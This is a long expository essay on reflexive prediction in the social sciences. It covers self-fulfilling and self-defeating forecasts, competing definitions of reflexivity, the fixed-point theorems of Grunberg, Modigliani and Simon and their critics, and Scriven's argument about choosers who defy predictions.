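# Studying agents who hold beliefs about the theories applied to them

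## How a theory changes the agents it describes

In the philosophy of science, reflexivity is the effect that people's beliefs about a theory have on its success. It can arise in economics, sociology, psychology and any other field whose subjects can find out what researchers think of them. Wheat growers' beliefs about a theory of wheat prices, for example, can affect its success because growers use forecasts to plan their planting. A theory of planetary motion has no such effect, since planets hold no beliefs about astronomy.

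A prediction is self-defeating when it turns out false because the people it concerns believed it. The standard example, about wheat growers, was already a stock one when the philosopher Roger Buck described it in a 1963 article, which *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes at the outset. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it, and turn so much land over to other purposes that the oversupply never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. If the economist had told nobody, the price would have fallen as he expected.

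Four things have to happen to produce this result. A general theory of the wheat market has to yield a specific prediction, such as a certain price in a certain season. The growers have to believe the prediction. They then have to switch to other crops, which they do because they want to earn a living and a low price makes wheat a poor use of land. Lastly, their separate decisions have to add up to a change large enough to move the price. The process can stop at any of these points. Growers may not believe the forecast, or may believe it but own land that can't grow anything else, or may switch in such small numbers that the price falls anyway. The economist doesn't have to announce a number, though. As Harel points out, people who accept a published theory can sometimes work out its predictions for themselves.

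Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, begins with the opposite case, a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist uses worthless theories to conclude that Smith's bank will soon collapse. The bank is sound, but when he publishes his prediction, customers hurry to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash and fails. The depositors, like the growers, believe a forecast and act in their own interests. But growers who expect a low price grow less wheat, which raises the price and moves the outcome away from the forecast, whereas each withdrawal brings the bank closer to the predicted failure.

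### Where the idea comes from

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the difficulty in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. Publishing a forecast changes the behaviour it predicts. If the forecaster corrects for that change and publishes the correction, the behaviour changes again, and the process seems to have no end. Much later, Morgenstern coined the term "theory absorption" for when people accept and use a theory that describes them.

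The best-known name for this effect comes from the sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He started from W. I. Thomas's maxim that situations which people define as real are real in their consequences. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes new behaviour that makes the false conception come true. His example was a fictitious bank, the Last National, which was solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money and made it insolvent within two days. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Noting that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit, he also held that the pattern occurs only in human affairs. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disputed that claim in 1956, and the philosophical debate grew out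 of his comment.

Merton's notion is wider than reflexivity. It covers beliefs that aren't theories, such as the rumour in the Last National story. It also covers cases where the believers and the people described are different, as in his main application, to racial discrimination. White trade unionists believed that Black workers were strikebreakers by disposition and kept them out of the unions, which left many Black workers with little work except as strikebreakers. The unionists' belief made the description come true. In the wheat market, by contrast, the growers hold beliefs about a theory that describes them.

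Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrows the notion of a self-fulfilling prophecy by requiring that at least some of the actors fail to see that their own belief helped to produce the reality that seems to confirm it. He finds this condition implicit in Merton's examples, such as the bank run, where depositors think the bank was unsound all along. The condition describes Merton's cases well, but it would leave out many that matter for scientific theories. A depositor who has read Merton and understands how a run works still does best to withdraw early, so the bank fails whether or not its customers understand why.

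In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper gave the phenomenon a third name, the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose attempts to escape a prophecy brought it about. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) quotes his definition, "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event", which Popper then extended to the influence of any piece of information on the situation it refers to. He wanted to know whether this effect endangers objective or precise prediction in the social sciences. That question needs a more precise definition than Popper's, because information can influence a situation in ways that don't depend on anyone believing it.

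### Four attempts at a definition

Buck offered the first careful definition. On his account, as Harel sets it out, a prediction is reflexive if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The prediction would have had the opposite truth-value if its dissemination status (roughly, whether it was public or private) had been different.
2. The status it actually had was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that made the difference.
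3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the status or its effects was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the predictor, to whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or to the people whom that person is addressing.

The published wheat forecast meets all four of Buck's conditions. Its truth-value depended on its publication, growers believed it because it was published, they acted on that belief, and the economist did not expect this. The fourth condition is odd, because whether a theory's subjects have affected its truth should not depend on whether anyone is surprised. Suppose that a ministry of agriculture issues the forecast every spring, knowing that growers will cut back and hoping that they do. Nothing abnormal or surprising happens, so Buck would have to say the forecast is not reflexive, even though the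 growers' belief has falsified it exactly as before.

George Romanos's 1973 definition leaves out both surprise and beliefs, and counts a prediction as reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style" is a "causal factor" in whether it proves true or false. The formulation is the form the prediction takes, such as English speech or Japanese characters, and the dissemination is the channel, such as television or word of mouth. Kopec combines the two because he regards a prediction as a proposition that people can express in many ways, with or without words. For example, a school that puts a new pupil into the reading group for poor performers expresses a prediction that she will perform poorly, at least to anyone who knows what the group is for.

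Kopec's more serious complaint concerns the words "causal factor", which Romanos took to mean that, according to some well-accepted theory, spreading the prediction is sufficient to bring about the predicted event. But the existence of an accepted theory affects whether anyone can know that a prediction is reflexive, not whether it is. The sufficiency condition also counts too many predictions as reflexive. If Smith's bank was going to collapse that week anyway, a run sufficient to sink it did not turn a false prediction into a true one. Kopec therefore calls a prediction strongly reflexive only when spreading it is sufficient to change its truth-value from what it would otherwise have been.

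That repair exposes another fault, which Kopec illustrates with an election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes among Americans who have made up their minds. Ten voters remain undecided, and each will toss a fair coin. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Jones now leads by nine, and Smith needs all ten coins. The announcement has raised Jones's chance of winning from below 0.1% to above 99.9%, but it has not guaranteed his victory, so the prediction is not strongly reflexive. A definition that excludes this case will exclude nearly every prediction in the social sciences, because chance nearly always plays some part in the outcome. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if its dissemination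 raises or lowers the probability of the predicted event, which makes reflexivity a matter of degree.

Lowe accepts that it comes in degrees but denies that probability is the right measure of them. His case comes from experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981. They tested the free rider hypothesis, whose strong form predicts that people will contribute nothing to a good that everyone can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Most groups contributed between 40 and 60 percent of their resources on average, but economics graduate students contributed about 20 percent. Their training may have made them less generous, or less generous people may choose economics. Lowe simplifies the case to isolate the conceptual point. He imagines one experiment in which the investigators tell some of the participants about the prediction of zero. Those participants give 20 percent,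 and the others give about 50.

The prediction has moved behaviour much closer to the predicted outcome, but it is still false and hardly any more probable than before. The total could be zero only if everybody in the uninformed group gave nothing, which was never going to happen. The case is therefore barely self-fulfilling by Kopec's measure, although many social scientists regard it as a model of self-fulfilment.

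The problem comes partly from Lowe's choice of prediction. If the hypothesis had been that informed participants will give less than 30 percent, the announcement might have raised its probability from almost zero to near certainty, and Kopec's measure would have registered the change. On the probabilistic account, how reflexive a prediction is depends heavily on how precisely it is stated. But this supports Lowe's argument as much as it weakens it, because few theories come with a margin of error, and many consist largely of idealisations that nobody expects to be strictly true. For these theories, we want to know whether the world has come to resemble them more closely.

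Lowe's final definition, from his 2021 book *Self-Fulfilling Science* and quoted by Harel, is that a scientific representation is self-fulfilling to the degree that actions responsive to its content help to bring about a closer match between the representation and its target than there would otherwise have been. He calls this match "conformation", a term from the philosopher Helen Longino that covers truth, similarity, fit and other kinds of representational success. Lowe doesn't define self-defeating representations, and Harel doubts that one can do so just by reversing his definition. The reversal seems easy for wheat, where the growers' response leaves the price further from the forecast than it would have been. Harder cases may exist, though Harel gives none.

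### Why belief in the content matters

An example from Harel shows why the phrase "responsive to its content" is the important addition. A scientist has a theory that predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in a given period. He publishes it in a journal with no thought of publicity. The theory is poor, and without coverage of his article its prediction would be too high. But newspaper editors notice the article, perhaps because he is well known or the topic is fashionable, and many run a story on it. They form no opinion on whether the prediction is true and may not even understand it, but their stories bring the total up to the predicted figure.

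This prediction is self-fulfilling under Romanos's and Kopec's definitions, because the way the scientist disseminated it made it come true. In a second example, nobody reads the prediction, not even an editor. A scholar predicts how many papers will appear in open, unreviewed journals in his field, and without his own paper the total would be one short of his figure. He publishes the prediction in one of those journals, which makes it correct.

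Harel presents these cases as evidence that the older definitions do not suit his purpose. He does not claim to refute them, since defenders of Romanos could accept both cases as reflexive. There is a practical reason not to accept both, however, because forecasters cannot correct for the two kinds of effect in the same way. The scholar with the open journal only has to count his own paper. If an unpublished forecast of 200 would have been right, he should publish 201, because publishing any number adds exactly one to the total. The editors, too, would have run their stories whatever the figure was. The wheat economist has no such remedy. If he raises his price forecast to allow for the growers' response, they respond to the new figure by planting more than they would have on the old one. He needs a number that is still right after people have acted on it, and such a number may not exist.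 This problem arises only when the response depends on the predicted figure.

Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, would draw the boundary elsewhere. He imagines the chairman of the US Federal Reserve delivering the annual economic forecast on national television in ancient Sumerian. Almost nobody understands it, so the forecast in effect remains private, but investors might still lose faith in the institution, and the economy might suffer. Michelson counts this as reflexivity and concludes that the distinction between private and public predictions is no longer useful. The example does show that a scientific institution can affect what it studies without communicating any result. But investors who sell because the chairman appears to have lost his mind are not responding to a forecast of growth or inflation, and any other speech in Sumerian would have had the same effect. The case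 resembles that of the newspaper editors, and the same reason counts against including it.

Still, Michelson is right that "public" is too crude a word for what counts. Harel makes the same point by noting that a theory can be public for years while its subjects dismiss it, and begin to affect them only when they change their minds. Suppose that growers ignore the economist's first published forecast, see it come true, and trust him the following year. He disseminates his forecasts as before, but growers now believe them. Buck's first condition is therefore wrong to locate the difference in dissemination, although his third contains the right idea, since it requires belief and action.

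### Before and after, or with and without

Harel's own definition makes reflexivity a relation between three things: a theory, the predictions that follow from it, and a set of agents. A theory T is self-defeating relative to two predictions of the same variable, P1 for an earlier period t1 and P2 for a later period t2, and relative to a set of agents A, if and only if:

1. P1 was true in t1 and P2 was false in t2;
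2. in t2 the agents believe that P2 is true;
3. their believing it explains their reaction;
4. their reaction is causally sufficient for P2 to be false.

For a self-fulfilling theory, "true" and "false" are swapped in the first and last conditions. In the self-defeating wheat case, the economist tests his theory before publishing it and finds that its price forecasts hold. After he publishes, the growers come to believe the theory and deduce from it that the price will be low in the coming season. They plant less, so the price ends up higher than they deduced, and the theory that used to work fails.

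Every earlier definition compares what happened with what would have happened if the prediction had stayed private or people had not acted on it. Harel instead compares two periods that both occurred, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the forecast, but anyone with the records can check whether last year's prediction came true. Buck had rejected comparisons over time because a single prediction of one event cannot be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Harel answers that a theory yields many predictions and can be right about one period and wrong about the next.

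That answers Buck, but three variations on the wheat story suggest that comparing periods cannot replace the counterfactual comparison.

In the first case, a drought strikes in the second season and would have pushed the price well above the forecast whatever the growers had done. But the growers believed the forecast and cut their planting, which was enough by itself to raise the price. All four conditions hold, so Harel must call the theory self-defeating, although the forecast would have failed just as badly if no grower had seen it. Kopec found the same fault in Romanos. In both, it comes from a condition that requires only that the reaction be sufficient.

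The second case is the reverse. The theory predicts well in the first season. Before the second season, the market changes in a way that would have made the theory wrong, but growers now believe it, and their planting keeps the price where the theory predicts. P1 and P2 are both true. Because there was no switch in truth value, Harel's definition does not count the theory as self-fulfilling, even though only the growers' belief kept it accurate. Theories that a whole profession has long accepted are likely to be in this position, and they are among the most important cases to detect.

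In the third variation, the growers have believed the theory for as long as anyone has kept records, so there is no earlier period without that belief to use for comparison. Harel's conditions do not strictly require such a period, since they do not specify what the agents believed in t1, but the comparison is pointless without one. If growers trusted the forecast in both years and it failed only in the second, something other than their coming to believe it made the difference.

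To meet Harel's third and fourth conditions, a statistician who finds that the theory worked before publication and failed afterwards still has to establish that belief explains the reaction and that the reaction was enough to falsify the prediction. She can hardly do so without some view of what the market would have done otherwise, so the counterfactual is now needed for these last two conditions instead of the first.

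Evidence can tell us more about counterfactuals than Harel suggests. No one can rerun a single wheat season, but an investigator can tell a theory to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. The difference between the two groups estimates the effect of believing the theory. Lowe's imaginary version of the free rider experiment has nearly this form, and he credits the older definitions with making the counterfactual explicit. Harel's check remains useful as a screen. If a theory failed before anyone had heard of it, it probably did not fail because people heard of it, and the earlier record will show this with little effort. But the record is only evidence of reflexivity, which is a difference between how well a theory does when its subjects believe it and how well it would have done if they had not.

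### Other things that go by the same name

Researchers disagree about what to call this difference. Harel prefers "reactivity" because he thinks the agents' reaction is central. Sociologists of economics say "performativity", a word they adapted from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than reporting one. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose definitions Lowe discusses, distinguishes three cases: people in the economy use economics, their use of it has some effect on the economy, or their use of it makes the economy more like its depiction. He calls the third "Barnesian" performativity. The borrowing from Austin can mislead, because saying "I promise" is enough to make a promise, but as the philosopher Uskali Mäki has argued, writing down a model of a market does not create the market. People have to take up the model and act on it,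 which is ordinary cause and effect. *Performative Power in Science* defines the term more broadly, to include any model, prediction, explanation or classification that alters the phenomenon it represents. Classifications raise a further difficulty, since people may change in response to a label until it no longer fits them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect.

These differences are mainly verbal, but reflexivity differs in substance from the observation effect, the change in people's behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is studying them. Psychologists and sociologists know versions of this as the Hawthorne effect or the experimenter effect. Factory workers who speed up because an investigator is timing them need not know his theory, and would speed up just the same if he held the opposite one. The observation effect and reflexive prediction both depend on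 people's awareness of the science that investigates them, which is why Michelson treats them together, but they have different remedies. Concealing the investigator removes the observation effect, but it would not have saved the wheat forecast, since nobody was watching the growers. The forecast would have held if the theory had been kept secret, but secrecy about the theory would not stop the factory workers from speeding up.

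The two effects can also occur together. Participants in an experiment sometimes guess what the experimenter expects and adjust their behaviour to suit. They adjust it because they know someone is studying them, and how they adjust it depends on the hypothesis they have guessed. An experimenter who sees the expected result must then ask whether the participants would have behaved the same way unobserved. She must also ask whether they would have done so had they guessed a different hypothesis, and only this second question concerns reflexivity.

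Finally, in sociology and anthropology, "reflexivity" often refers to the researcher. A reflexive ethnographer asks how her own class, nationality or training affects what she notices and what people are willing to tell her. This can improve a study even if its subjects never learn what she concluded. The wheat economist could have examined his own assumptions and found nothing wrong with them, and the price would still have gone up.

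## When a published prediction can still come true

Morgenstern thought a forecaster could never finish correcting a forecast for people's response to its publication. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that, under conditions they considered normal, at least one forecast will still be right after people have acted on it. They assumed that the forecaster could already make a correct private prediction, one that the people it concerns never hear. This set aside every other difficulty, such as bad data or a bad theory, and left only the question of whether publication adds a new one.

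Suppose the price of wheat can be anything from 0 to 20, and growers plant more when they expect a higher price, which brings the price down. If they all expect a price of P, the actual price is 12 − 0.5P. This formula is their reaction function, R(P), which gives the outcome when people believe the prediction P. Without a forecast, growers expect last year's price of 12, and the price comes out at 6, so the correct private prediction is 6. If the economist publishes 6, growers plant less and the price is 9. If he publishes 9, the price is 7.5. But if he publishes 8, the price is 12 − 4, which is 8. Mathematicians call such a number, for which R(P) = P, a fixed point.

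The economist can find 8 by solving the equation P = 12 − 0.5P, without publishing or even calculating a series of corrections. Buck overlooked this and took the theorem to mean that a correct public prediction is possible if successive corrections converge. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this reading "an admittedly tempting mistake". Their theorem is about whether a correct prediction exists, and one can exist even if repeated correction never reaches it.

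The published forecast of 8 is also an odd case for the definitions of reflexivity. If the economist had not published it, growers would have gone on expecting 12, the price would have been 6, and the forecast would have been wrong. Publication made it true, so Kopec would have to call it self-fulfilling, even though the growers respond to it in the same way that makes a forecast of 6 self-defeating.

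### Why a fixed point must exist

The argument works even if the reaction function R isn't a straight line, as long as R is continuous and the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value. Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The gap between the outcome and the forecast is R(P) − P. It cannot be negative when the economist publishes the lowest possible price, because the actual price cannot be lower, and for the same reason it cannot be positive when he publishes the highest. In the wheat example, the gap is 12 at the bottom of the range and −18 at the top. Because the gap changes without jumping as the forecast rises, it must be zero somewhere in the range, and a forecast published there comes true. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, this is where the curve meets the diagonal line on which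 the two are equal.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, covers the more general case of predicting several things at once, such as the prices of wheat, barley and bread. If a continuous function maps every point of a closed, bounded region without holes or dents to a point in the same region, at least one point is mapped to itself. Grunberg and Modigliani used the theorem to extend their result to any number of variables.

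There may be more than one fixed point. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect others to do so, a forecast that nobody will withdraw comes true, and so does a forecast that everybody will. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, "hermits". In its model, when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can be possible even if a correct private one is not. A forecaster who doesn't know what depositors expect of one another can't privately predict what they will do, but if he publishes a forecast and they all believe it, they will expect the same thing and act as he predicted.

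### What the forecaster has to know

To find the fixed point, the economist has to know R, which depends partly on how many growers believe him. Palacio-Vera points out that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Suppose half the growers believe the economist and the other half still expect 12. The price is then 9 − 0.25P, and the correct forecast is 7.2. If he assumes everyone believes him and publishes 8, the price will be 7. If nobody believes him, the price will be 6 whatever he publishes, so the correct public forecast is the same as the private one. The fixed point exists in every case, but the economist will miss it if he misjudges how many growers believe him.

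Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that private prediction is possible, and they thought this already implied that a forecaster can know how people will react to a published forecast. As Harel quotes them, anyone who can predict privately must be able to ascertain how people form expectations from the information they have and how they act on those expectations. If so, he can also work out how they will respond once his forecast is added to that information.

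The theorem makes public prediction no harder in principle than private prediction, but only for a forecaster who knows how the growers would behave in situations that his own announcement would create for the first time. A forecaster with a complete theory of the growers knows this, but one who predicts well in private may not. Growers who have heard no forecast expect 12, so the private forecaster needs to know only that an expectation of 12 leads to a price of 6. He may have learned this from years in which they expected nothing else. To publish successfully, he must also know what they would do if they expected 8, and his records contain no year in which they did.

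### Elections and the 50 percent mark

Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and political science, applied the argument to elections in a paper published the same year, 1954. Polls can shift votes towards the candidate who is ahead, the "bandwagon effect", or towards the one who is behind, the "underdog effect". Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers still disagree about the strength of both effects. Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct forecast despite these effects. A candidate's share of the vote must be between 0 and 100 percent, so if the actual share varies continuously with the published one, there is at least one forecast that will still be correct after it is published.

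Suppose that Smith would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but that she loses one point to her opponent for every four points by which a published forecast puts her above 50 percent. If a pollster publishes 60, she gets 57.5, but if he publishes 58, she gets 58. Voters who know that he lowered the figure to account for this effect have no reason to discount it, since 58 is the share she will receive.

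In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven imagines a two-way race in which some of a candidate's supporters will vote for his opponent if a forecast has him winning, perhaps because they want him to make a good showing without taking office. Suppose he gets 52 percent of the vote if the published forecast is below 50 percent, and 48 percent if it is 50 or more. Every forecast below 50 is then too low, and every forecast of 50 or more is too high. No forecast comes true because the reaction function jumps from 52 to 48 without touching the diagonal, where the result would equal the forecast.

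The pollster may know exactly how each of these voters will respond to any forecast. If, without a published forecast, they assume that their candidate will lose, he can privately predict 52 percent and be right. But no public forecast can be correct, because the voters' responses, though fully known and perfectly regular, would make any published figure wrong.

A jump doesn't always rule out a correct forecast. If the candidate lost only one point of support, he would get 51 percent after any forecast of 50 or more, and a forecast of 51 would be correct. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. When continuity fails, as Harel says, a fixed point may or may not exist, so we have to examine the particular case.

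### Whole votes, round numbers and price tags

Several critics have argued that continuity fails nearly everywhere. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that vote shares are not a continuous quantity. Harel illustrates the point with a town of ten voters, where a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10 percent, never 25 or 62.4. Barrow (1998) made the same complaint in *In short*, a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, where he wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering the reviewer Steven Durlauf, who had written that Barrow's criticism of Simon's mathematics "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction.

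The mathematical objection is correct. Suppose a candidate in the ten-voter town gets six votes if the forecast is five or fewer, and five votes if it is six or more. Then no whole-number forecast comes true, but the best forecast is wrong by only one vote. More generally, if raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some whole-number forecast must be within one vote of the result. The result minus the forecast is zero or more when the forecast is zero, and zero or less when the forecast equals the number of voters. Each one-vote increase in the forecast changes this gap by at most two votes, so for some forecast the gap must be 1, 0 or −1. One vote may decide the election in a town of ten, but no pollster in a city of a million would mind being wrong by one vote.

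Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, raised the related objection that voters read a forecast of 42.8752 percent as 42.9 or 43, so their response moves in steps. This can also remove a fixed point. Suppose voters who hear 43 give the candidate 43.6 percent, while those who hear 44 give her 43.3. If they could take in decimals and their response changed steadily in between, a forecast of about 43.46 would come true. Because they round, they read 43.46 as 43 and give her 43.6, and they read 43.6 as 44 and give her 43.3. A published forecast of 43 would still be only 0.6 points off.

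In *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, the sociologist Richard Henshel (1995) disputed the assumption of continuity in markets. He observed that shops charge $39.99 rather than $40 because many customers resist prices that start with a four. If the shops are right, demand drops suddenly at $40 and probably again at $50. He suggested that the theorem might be logically valid but true of nothing. Harel accepts the example and concludes that R cannot be continuous when the forecast concerns a price.

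Henshel's evidence concerns how much people buy at the price on the tag, whereas R relates a forecast price to the price that results, so the evidence doesn't by itself show that R jumps. A sudden drop in demand at $40 makes R jump only if people also respond differently to a forecast of $40 than to one of $39.99. Some shoppers may do so, for instance by hurrying to buy before the price goes up. Wheat growers deciding what to plant have less reason to care whether the forecast starts with a 3 or a 4.

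The total wheat harvest can vary almost continuously with the forecast even if each grower plants a whole field or none of it, because growers with different soils, debts and machinery switch at different prices. A large jump requires many people to share the same threshold. Elections have such a threshold at 50 percent, where the forecast winner changes, which is why Scriven's example is more damaging than the fact that votes come in whole numbers.

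Simon answered Aubert, Øfsti and Østerberg in a four-page reply in 1982, and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon, 1997). The later title suggests a possible answer to the objections about whole votes and rounding, since a forecast can be accurate without being exact. But Øfsti and Østerberg also argued that Simon's proof relied mainly on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics, and approximation can't answer that criticism. Brouwer's theorem assumes a continuous reaction function, and whether a particular electorate has one depends on its voters.

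Elections offer only limited evidence here. In *Opinion Polling and Election Predictions*, Northcott describes polling as a rare empirical success for social science and argues that abstract criteria were a poor guide to whether it would succeed. Published forecasts have evidently come close to the result in at least some elections, but this can happen either because the pollster correctly allowed for voters' response or because hardly anyone responded. In the second case, R is almost flat and the fixed point almost equals the private prediction, so publishing the forecast poses no difficulty.

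### Approximate and probabilistic forecasts

A pollster can allow for small jumps by publishing a range. With Scriven's voters, any single figure will be off by at least two points, since even a forecast of exactly 50 percent produces 48. The pollster could say that the candidate will get between 47 and 53 percent, which is true whether he ends up with 48 or 52, but newspapers and voters want to know who will win. A wider range doesn't help with that question, because predicting either result produces the other.

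Publishing a probability helps if it makes the voters' response gradual. If some supporters desert when the forecast gives their candidate a 40 percent chance, others at 55 and others at 70, his actual chance changes a little at a time and can match the published one. But there may be no correct probability to publish if the response still jumps at the same point. Suppose that turnout is uncertain, so that the candidate has a 20 percent chance of winning if the published probability is 50 percent or more, and an 80 percent chance if it is less. No published probability is then correct.

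Even when a correct probability exists, a forecaster may have a reason not to publish it. People who evaluate probabilistic forecasts often use a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who cannot affect the event minimizes her average penalty only by stating the probability she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Suppose, however, that a candidate's chance of winning is 20 percent plus six-tenths of the published probability. Only a forecast of 50 percent is then correct, and it incurs a penalty of 0.25 whether he wins or loses. If the forecaster instead announces that he is certain to win, his chance rises to 80 percent and her average penalty falls to 0.20. She scores better with a forecast she knows is false because it makes the election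 easier to predict.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves a general version of this result. For any strictly proper rule, there is some response under which a dishonest forecast scores best, although a careful choice of rule can bring the best-scoring forecast very close to an honest one. So even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster who wants a good record may not announce it.

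### When a forecast gives away information

People in a market may be able to infer something about a forecaster's data from the forecast, even if they don't care about the predicted price. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied this in a model of general exchange equilibrium under uncertainty, where people trade at prices that balance supply and demand in all markets at once. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

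A case much simpler than Jordan's shows how this could happen. Suppose good and bad harvests abroad are equally common, and a forecaster knows which has occurred but most traders don't. If these traders remain ignorant, the price is 10 after a good harvest and 12 after a bad one. If they learn about the harvest, they trade differently, and the price is 11 either way. If the forecaster publishes 10 in good years and 12 in bad ones, traders who know her method can infer the harvest, so the price is 11 and she is always wrong. If she publishes 11 every year, traders learn nothing from the forecast, so the price is 10 or 12 and she is wrong again. Other numbers fail too, because traders can infer the harvest whenever her forecasts for good and bad years differ, and only then. No exact forecast of the year's price can therefore be right in both kinds of year.

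She can make a correct statistical forecast by saying every year that the price is equally likely to be 10 or 12. To do so, she has to ignore what she knows about the harvest, which illustrates Jordan's restriction on data. She could also publish 11.00 in good years and 11.01 in bad ones. Traders who understood the code would learn about the harvest, the price would be 11, and she would never be wrong by more than a cent. An approximately correct forecast is therefore possible in this small market, because traders can infer the harvest from an arbitrarily small difference between the two forecasts.

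The jump in this example comes from a change in what people know, not from a shared threshold or a habit of rounding. It would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational and could read any number of decimals. A defender of the theorem would therefore find Jordan's result harder to dismiss than the examples with votes and price tags, at least for markets where forecasters know things that traders want to know.

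### People who want the forecast to fail

Buck's growers falsify the forecast by accident, but someone else may want it to be false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this case to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin before the other chooses. They agreed that correct public prediction is impossible under such rules, but thought the case did not "seem to be empirically important".

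Harel turns the comparison into a two-stage game. A scientist publishes a prediction of some quantity, and an agent then sets that quantity to any value. The scientist scores 1 if the value matches the prediction, the agent scores 1 if it doesn't, and the other player scores 0. Because the agent moves second and controls the outcome, the agent can always do better by choosing a value other than the one predicted, so the prediction is false in every equilibrium.

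By the theorem, a continuous response always leaves some forecast true, so anyone who defeats every forecast of a bounded quantity must have a response that jumps. Scriven overlooks this when he claims that a person can falsify statistical predictions about himself just as easily as individual ones. In his example, someone hears that he will pick from the first half of a list of options r percent of the time, and instead does so (100 − r) percent of the time. That defeats every forecast except 50 percent. To defeat them all, he needs a rule that jumps, such as always picking from the first half when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and never when it is more.

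Harel suggests that people sometimes deliberately prove predictions about them wrong under price controls. In his example, a chief economist at the ministry of agriculture sets the price of wheat after predicting how much growers will supply at that price. The growers want a higher price, so they deliberately produce less than he predicted and accept lower profits that season. The resulting shortage discredits him, and the minister raises the price. Harel proposes that such behavior may cause some of the shortages that follow real price caps, such as those on food in Hungary.

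Shortages under a price cap may be deliberate, as Harel suggests, but they also have a simpler explanation. A firm that makes too little money at the capped price will cut production even if it has never heard of the ministry's forecast. Harel acknowledges that his account doesn't rule out other explanations, and that firms would hide such a scheme if they had one. The scheme would also require coordination, because a single grower can't cause a national shortage, and each member of a group would gain by producing the profitable amount while the others cut back. Harel's explanation is therefore more plausible for a market with a few large firms than for one with thousands of farms. It is most plausible for individuals, who control their own choices completely and sometimes have a good reason to surprise an opponent.

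### Predictions that nobody announces

Scriven argued that even keeping a prediction secret may not protect a forecaster from a determined opponent, because an intelligent opponent can work out the prediction for himself. He called a person "contrapredictive" if he has more to gain from proving the predictor wrong than he could lose by taking his least favourite option. He thought such people were common in cards, business, love and war.

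Scriven's proof assumes that the chooser knows all the information the predictor has about him, including any laws of psychology the predictor uses, and can calculate its consequences before he has to act. Suppose the information implies that the chooser will take a particular option. He calculates this too and takes a different one, so some of the information must have been false. True information therefore cannot imply any particular choice. Scriven remarks that a secret prediction is still a prediction, but here the predictor cannot make a correct one even in secret.

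Even with only two options, the predictor cannot guarantee success by working out his prediction and then reversing it. The reversal is part of his method, and the chooser can duplicate the whole method, including any further reversals, and defy the final prediction. Scriven also answered the objection that if we really knew everything about a person, he would have to do what we predicted. In his experiment, a predictor announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven does the opposite. A predictor who merely guesses has an even chance, on each trial, of announcing what an omniscient one would have announced. After ten trials, the chance that he has never done so is less than one in a thousand, so Scriven, who has defied him every time, has almost certainly defied an announcement that an omniscient predictor would have made.

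In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out a gap in Scriven's proof. The predictor's failure shows that the choice was unpredictable only if he had enough time and computing power to finish his calculation. The chooser must also be able to finish his own, or he won't know what to defy. Scriven silently assumes that both conditions can hold at once, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose that each has to trace every step of the other's calculation and then take one more step to reach a conclusion. If the predictor can take a million steps, the chooser needs a million and one, and then the predictor needs a million and two. In that case, at least one of them fails to finish, however much calculation the two can do.

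If the chooser doesn't finish his calculation, he can't defy the prediction, and it may well be right. If the predictor doesn't finish his, he can only guess, but a faster predictor might have succeeded. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser whom he cannot predict. They deny that this proves Scriven's conclusion that there is a chooser whom no predictor could predict. Scriven could get that result by imagining a chooser who can calculate without limit. But then a predictor could be unlimited too, and unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to grant that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

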